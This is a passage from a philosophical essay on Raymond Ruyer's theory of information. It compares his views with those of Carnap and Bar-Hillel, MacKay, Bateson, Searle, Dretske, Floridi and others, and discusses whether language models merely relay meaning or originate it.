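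Ruyer also answered this, using an old objection to Darwin that selection explains how badly adapted forms disappear but not how the good ones were invented. His answer is connected with his term "anti-chance" (*antihasard*), which Blanchard reports he applied to human consciousness. The bookseller Schweitzer Online lists a chapter of the book titled "Negative Anti-chance and Positive Anti-chance". These terms fit his objection if negative anti-chance only filters out some of what chance produces, and positive anti-chance is an activity that works towards a form. Selection would then be purely negative anti-chance. footnotes2plato adds a related reply, drawn from Ruyer and the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, that selection can only sort among organisms that already strive to live.

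Mutation supplies the variants that selection needs, and selection affects which variants can arise next, because each generation starts from the survivors of the last. This is why the device that keeps its correct letters needs so few rounds. Selection requires only things that copy themselves with occasional errors, and to call this striving is to assume the panpsychism that Ruyer wanted to support. His reply is better for the first things that copied themselves, since natural selection can't explain how they arose.

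### Bonsack's objection

The philosopher François Bonsack raised a different objection at a symposium on information at Royaumont in 1965. According to Gagnon, he objected that Ruyer made human beings the only origin of information. The first edition of Ruyer's book said that the information in the organisation of the early universe had no significance for its later organisation. Gagnon thinks this implies that the world cannot sustain order unless a human being imparts it. That would be a strange view, especially for Ruyer, who found purposive activity throughout nature. Gagnon at least partly agrees with Bonsack.

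The objection is a good one, since tree rings recorded wet and dry summers long before anybody could read them. *Que reste-t-il de la théologie à l'âge électronique ?* notes that Bonsack was responding to the 1954 edition, before Ruyer made his cuts. Ruyer's broader view, in which human consciousness is only one case of a purposive activity that also forms embryos, largely escapes the objection. But it gives up part of the telephone argument, in which the machine needs human beings to feed it. If an embryo can draw on themes without a human being, Ruyer needs a separate argument that no artefact could. His argument is that engineers assemble a machine from parts external to one another, so it is never present to itself as a whole. This restates his theory of self-survey, which the conservation of information does not support.

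### Language models as relays

Some of Ruyer's readers now apply the argument to language models, AI systems trained on large collections of text to write one word at a time. In footnotes2plato, the philosopher Matthew Segall calls such a model a relay, a "semantic conveyor belt" for meanings that living people put into its training text. He accepts that it can combine words in new ways but denies that this originates meaning. As evidence, he cites model collapse, in which models deteriorate when trained on their own output.

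Model collapse is a real effect, and the data processing inequality explains it. If each model learns only from the output of the one before, the models form a chain of noisy relays. Rare words are among the first to disappear. A word that occurs once in every 1,000 words has about a 37 per cent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of being absent from a sample of 1,000 words, and a model that learns only from that sample will never learn it.

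However, developers don't have to train models like this. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) that several prominent collapse scenarios are easy to avoid and assume conditions that poorly match real ones. Developers can keep the original text and add measurements or corrections from outside the chain. Collapse is also a poor test of whether something has a mind, because scribes who copy only from one another's copies lose information too.

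A recent discovery tests the word "relay" more directly. The 3-SAT problem asks whether any choice of values for a set of true-or-false variables meets every condition on a list, where each condition involves three variables. With 100 variables there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ choices. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that the time any method needs grows exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI released a refutation that its AI had produced, with a computer-checked proof (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). Anthropic, a rival company, published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), where o(n) is an exponent that grows more slowly than the number of variables n. One of Anthropic's Claude models had found the core algorithm without human input on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's release.

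A follower of Ruyer can say that people posed the problem, wrote the mathematics that the model learned from and decided that a faster method was worth having. The algorithm also follows from the definitions, as the factors 83 and 97 follow from 8,051, so the model added no Shannon information. It recovered something that was already there, without understanding it.

The other reading is that a relay passes on only what somebody put into it. Nobody had put this algorithm into the model, because nobody knew it, and the hypothesis was that no such algorithm existed. The algorithm was implicit in the definitions, but so is every theorem that human mathematicians have proved, so if they originated something, the model did too.

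The second reading is better on the question of relays, since a telephone never delivers a message that nobody has spoken into it. The first reading may still be right that the model understood nothing, but that claim has to rest on Ruyer's account of consciousness. A limit on how much information a machine can carry is not evidence of whether it understands.

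## Later theories of semantic information and Ruyer's place among them

Ruyer needed an account of what messages mean, and others were looking for one too. In an endorsement of the English translation that appears on Schweitzer Online, the philosopher Luciano Floridi credits Ruyer with "often anticipating much later debates". This could mean that Ruyer had these ideas first, that later writers learned from him, or only that they reached similar conclusions independently. His claim to have been first is weak, because at least two theories of meaning were already in circulation when his book came out.

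### Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measure

In *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (1952), Rudolf Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel proposed a way to measure a sentence's semantic content. They had already noticed that people were drawing conclusions about meaning from the engineers' theory, a habit Ruyer would later complain about. They also mention that Jean Ville had treated information as a semantic concept in a talk in Paris in 1949, so Ruyer was not the first to do so, even in France.

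On Carnap and Bar-Hillel's theory, a sentence informs by ruling out possibilities. Take three independent yes-or-no facts about a house: the light is on (A), the door is locked (B) and the cat is in (C). There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible cases. The information in a sentence s is

inf(s) = −log₂ m(s)

where m(s) is the probability of s before any evidence comes in. If all eight cases are equally probable, m(s) is the share of them in which s is true.

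| Sentence | Cases it leaves open | Information |
|---|---|---|
| A or not A | 8 of 8 | 0 bits |
| A or B | 6 of 8 | 0.42 bits |
| A | 4 of 8 | 1 bit |
| A and B | 2 of 8 | 2 bits |
| A and B and C | 1 of 8 | 3 bits |
| A and not A | 0 of 8 | infinite |

The formula looks like Shannon's log₂(1/p), but p is the probability that a source will send a message, while m is the probability that the sentence is true. "The door is locked" carries 1 bit no matter how often people say it.

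Carnap and Bar-Hillel also distinguished the amount of information in a sentence from its content, which is the set of cases the sentence rules out. A and B carry 1 bit each, but they have different contents because they rule out different cases. This partly meets Ruyer's objection that meaning is a quality and not a quantity, because the theory defines content as well as amount.

It can even measure cases where a whole carries more information than the sum of its parts. Suppose a thing has one of 64 possible combinations of properties. One sentence narrows these down to 32, and another to a different 32, with only one combination in common. Each sentence alone carries 1 bit, but together they leave one combination and so carry 6 bits. Ruyer thought that grasping a whole took a conscious reader, but a short calculation is enough to find this one.

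In Carnap and Bar-Hillel's theory, a contradiction carries the most information, a result they accepted, calling it "too informative to be true". "17 × 19 = 323" carries none, because they assumed an ideal receiver who knows all of mathematics. They granted that the equation might tell an actual person a good deal, as the factors of 8,051 do, but regarded that as a different, psychological sense of information. They left what a sender intends and what a receiver takes from a message to a later theory.

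Those were the matters Ruyer cared about most. He could add that the theory assumes we already know what each word stands for. We can use it to calculate how much "the door is locked" rules out only after somebody has settled what counts as a door and as locked. This gap is real, but it doesn't show that only a conscious being could fill it.

### MacKay and readiness to act

In 1951 the British physicist Donald MacKay spoke at one of the Macy conferences, where Wiener and others met to discuss cybernetics. According to *What is Information?*, a survey of the concept's history, he proposed there to define information as a change in the receiver's mind-set. He developed the idea in papers he later collected in *Information, Mechanism and Meaning* (MacKay, 1969). On his account, a message's meaning for someone lies in how it changes what that person is ready to do.

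A driver who hears that a bridge is closed may do nothing about it all day, so a behaviourist looking for a response will find none. But she is now ready to take another road if she has to cross the river. If she thinks the speaker meant a different bridge, the meaning she receives differs from the one he intended. MacKay distinguished both the received and the intended meaning from the conventional meaning of the words.

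*Information, meaning and physics* (Anta 2023) places MacKay in an "English school" that wanted to explain how scientists gain knowledge through measurement. MacKay hoped to bring Shannon's measure into a larger theory with "a natural, precise and objectively definable place for the concept of meaning". His approach failed to catch on, according to *What is Information?*, because nobody could measure a change of mind-set, whereas Shannon had a number and could prove theorems about it.

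MacKay is the closest to Ruyer among his contemporaries. The driver's readiness is much like a theme, since it fixes what she has to achieve and leaves the route open. But a navigation program that marks the bridge as closed will also choose different routes when asked for one. MacKay's definition gives no reason to exclude the program, so Ruyer would have had to explain how readiness in a living being differs from readiness in a program. He would answer that the driver is aware of what she is doing, but this assumes the theory of consciousness that he wanted to support with the facts about meaning.

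### Bateson's difference

The anthropologist Gregory Bateson, who also attended the Macy conferences, defined information as "a difference that makes a difference". He contrasted a kicked ball, which moves with the energy of the kick, with a kicked dog, which receives information from the kick and runs away on energy from its own food. So far this is close to Ruyer, who also refused to treat an animal's response as the effect of a push.

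They disagreed about where the mind is. For Bateson, a man felling a tree is part of a circuit that runs from the cut in the trunk to his eyes, brain and muscles, then to the axe and back to the cut. Each stroke corrects the last, and the mental process belongs to the whole circuit. Claparède-Petitpierre objects that this leaves out the man's intention to fell the tree. A larger circuit might account for part of that intention, since a low woodpile could send a man out for wood much as a cold room switches on a boiler. But no circuit of this kind explains how it feels to be cold, and Bateson deliberately left feeling out of his method.

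Ruyer's argument about origins also does little to challenge Bateson's account. For Bateson, the differences already exist in the world and a brain only decodes and transforms them, so it has nothing to originate.

Claparède-Petitpierre concludes that the two views are complementary, with Bateson describing mind from the outside and Ruyer from the inside. This conclusion is reasonable, but Ruyer would have found it hard to accept. He thought that an animal's intentions guide its movements, so he could not limit his own view to describing feelings and leave Bateson's to explain all behaviour.

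### Searle's Chinese room

The closest match to Ruyer's conclusion appears in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), by the American philosopher John Searle. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man matches the characters by their shapes, follows the rules and passes out other characters, which are good answers to the questions. The people outside take him for a Chinese speaker, but he has not understood a word. Searle argued that a computer running the same rules has nothing that the man lacks, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

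Critics replied that the man is only one part of the room, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even if he does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, so that he was the whole system, and he still would not understand. Defenders of the reply think this would put two systems in one head, in which case the man's failure to understand is no evidence about whether the other system understands. Philosophers still disagree about this.

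Ruyer had said in 1954 that the symbols in a machine mean something only to the people who use it, so on this point he anticipated Searle. But Searle's argument is better because it assumes that the machine performs perfectly, while Ruyer usually expected it to fail, as with the postman's misspelt address. *Raymond Ruyer Test Drives a Tesla* (2023), by one of the book's translators, notes that Ruyer found it difficult to imagine machines succeeding at crosswords, translation or chess, although he also discussed self-driving cars remarkably early. Each time a machine succeeds at such a task, it removes one of Ruyer's examples without affecting Searle's argument.

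Searle and Ruyer also disagreed about what the machine lacks. Searle thought that brains produce understanding through their biology, and that an artefact with the same causal powers could think. Ruyer thought the brain was an instrument for themes that lie outside space and time. A reader can accept Searle's Chinese room argument without accepting Ruyer's view of the brain.

### Information without a mind

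Another American philosopher, Fred Dretske, took nearly the opposite view a year later in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. For Dretske, a signal carries the information that something is so if, given the signal and what the receiver already knows, the probability that it is so is 1. As Adams explains in *The Informational Turn in Philosophy*, information theory attracted Dretske because the world could take the place of Shannon's source, with the mind of a would-be knower as the receiver. The information is there whether or not anybody receives it. For example, a river gauge that reads three metres carries the information that the water is three metres deep, even if nobody looks at it.

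Dretske agreed with Ruyer that Shannon's averages do not specify the content of a particular message. But he did not think a mind had to supply that content, and the faulty yes-or-no line shows why this is plausible. Because the fault swaps the answers, "no" at the receiving end reliably indicates "yes" at the sending end. The signal still carries the sender's answer, and anyone who knows about the fault can read it.

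Dretske's definition of information had trouble accounting for error. On his definition, a signal can carry the information that it is raining only if it is raining, but a person can say "it is raining" on a dry day and still be understood. Meaning therefore has to be more than the information a signal carries. Dretske tried to explain the difference through how a creature learns and what its inner states are for. Ruyer was right that there is a gap between signal and meaning, but Dretske and others have tried to close it without appealing to anything outside nature.

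### Floridi on truth and readers

Unlike Ruyer, Floridi requires information to be true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005), he defines semantic information as data that are well formed, meaningful and truthful. False statements are therefore not information, and neither is a contradiction, which is infinitely informative in Carnap and Bar-Hillel's theory.

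To say how informative a statement is, Floridi uses its distance Θ from the situation it describes:

ι = 1 − Θ²

A true and fully accurate description has a distance of Θ = 0 and gets the top score of 1. A tautology has Θ = 1 and a contradiction has Θ = −1, so both score 0. A true but vague statement with Θ = 0.5 scores 0.75.

The encyclopedia gives the example of a caterer preparing for an event that will have exactly 200 guests. The false statement "there will be 201 guests" is more useful to the caterer than the true statement "there will be between 100 and 200." Floridi allows for this by distinguishing being informative from being information. Ruyer did not need this distinction, because for him a message conveys a meaning whether or not it is true. Although Floridi's view is better suited to knowledge, Ruyer's works better for conversation, because people have to understand a lie before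 it can deceive them.

Floridi has also asked whether information needs an informee, someone whom it informs. He holds that Egyptian hieroglyphs, which nobody could read for well over a thousand years, had a meaning all that time, and that the Rosetta Stone only made it accessible. This is a good objection to making the reader the source of meaning, as Ruyer did with the machine-made poem. Jean-François Champollion, who deciphered the hieroglyphs in the 1820s, could have got them wrong, so he was not free to supply whatever meaning he liked.

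However, Egyptian scribes wrote the hieroglyphs, so the example does not show whether information can exist without an informer, which is the possibility that Gagnon says Ruyer rejected. Tree rings are a better test, since nobody wrote them. Floridi classes them as environmental information, a category that had no obvious place in Ruyer's thinking in 1954.

### Information that keeps a system going

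In 2018 Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert defined semantic information as the information a system has about its surroundings that is causally necessary for the system to continue existing. This definition requires neither a language nor a mind. To test for such information, they scramble the correlation between the system and its surroundings, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the system then does worse.

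A bacterium in a dish might have an internal state that matches both the side its food is on, left or right, and the colour of the lid, red or blue, which makes no difference to the bacterium. If all four combinations are equally likely, the mutual information between the bacterium and its surroundings is 2 bits. Scrambling the match with the food would send half of such bacteria the wrong way, and they would starve, but scrambling the match with the lid would do no harm, so only 1 of the 2 bits is semantic.

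Ruyer would have liked much of this definition. It separates information that matters to an organism from mere correlation, and the purpose belongs to the organism rather than to an engineer. A thermostat would last just as well on a shelf, so what it registers about the room is not semantic information for it. But a robot that used its sensors to find a charging point could have semantic information without any awareness, which Ruyer could not have accepted.

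Ruyer would also have objected that Kolchinsky and Wolpert judge how well a system maintains itself by how low its entropy stays, since he denied that negentropy measures organisation. His objection has some force, because only a small part of what people tell each other helps them survive. A novel can mean a great deal to a reader without helping to keep her alive, and a soldier may fully understand an order that will get him killed.

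More recent work has extended this approach without bringing back a conscious reader. Stuart Bartlett and colleagues, including Kolchinsky, argued in *Physics of Life* (2025) that living things are distinctive because they actively acquire and use information to sustain themselves. They suggested that scientists could look for signs of this on other planets. The proposal separates organisms from other things close to where Ruyer did, but by a difference that experiments could measure.

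### Was Ruyer in dialogue with the field?

The resemblances do not show how closely Ruyer followed the debate in his own time. Alix Veilhan charges in *Raymond Ruyer et la cybernétique* (2021) that he was mostly developing his own system. The chronology gives this charge some support, since, as Blanchard points out, Ruyer already had his theory of purpose when he came across information theory in the 1950s.

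Gagnon concedes that Ruyer could steer a subject in his own direction. In *La gnose de Princeton* (1974), Ruyer claimed to be reporting the ideas of a group of American astrophysicists. Gagnon was astonished to discover that the system was Ruyer's own, and that he had used the story to find readers despite the Parisian intellectuals who ignored him. But Gagnon doubts that the same suspicion applies to the book on cybernetics. He thinks some of the translators' notes could show real connections between Ruyer's arguments and still-open questions about information.

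Both have a point. Ruyer's conclusion came from his earlier philosophy, but he took the first premise of his argument about machines from Wiener's book. He found a real difficulty in what Wiener had written, even though he had already made up his mind.

### Simondon and the English translations

The publisher's description on Schweitzer Online calls Ruyer "a major influence on Simondon and Deleuze" but cites no passage from either. Gilbert Simondon, a French philosopher of technology, completed his two main works in 1958, so he could have used Ruyer's book. In *Du mode d'existence des objets techniques* he contrasts living beings, which turn information into new forms and stay open to interpreting more of it, with machines, whose construction fixes how they work, and Ruyer could have written much the same.

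Simondon thought that new forms arise as tensions within a system resolve, as when a crystal grows in a saturated solution. Ruyer thought that the possible forms already existed, and Gagnon reports that he considered theories of emergence incoherent. Simondon had also read Wiener, so the dissatisfaction with cybernetics that he shared with Ruyer is weak evidence of Ruyer's influence. The evidence that Ruyer influenced Gilles Deleuze is firmer, since Deleuze cites him in several books, though mainly on living form and the brain rather than on information.

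Little of Ruyer's work was available to English-speaking philosophers. Monoskop's *Raymond Ruyer* lists one article in the journal *Diogenes*, "The Mystery of Reproduction and The Limits of Automatism", published in translation in 1964. His first book to appear in English was *Neofinalism* in 2016, followed by *The Genesis of Living Forms* in 2020 and then the book on cybernetics. Searle and Dretske published their arguments at least 35 years before any of these books appeared in English, and probably developed them without Ruyer's help.
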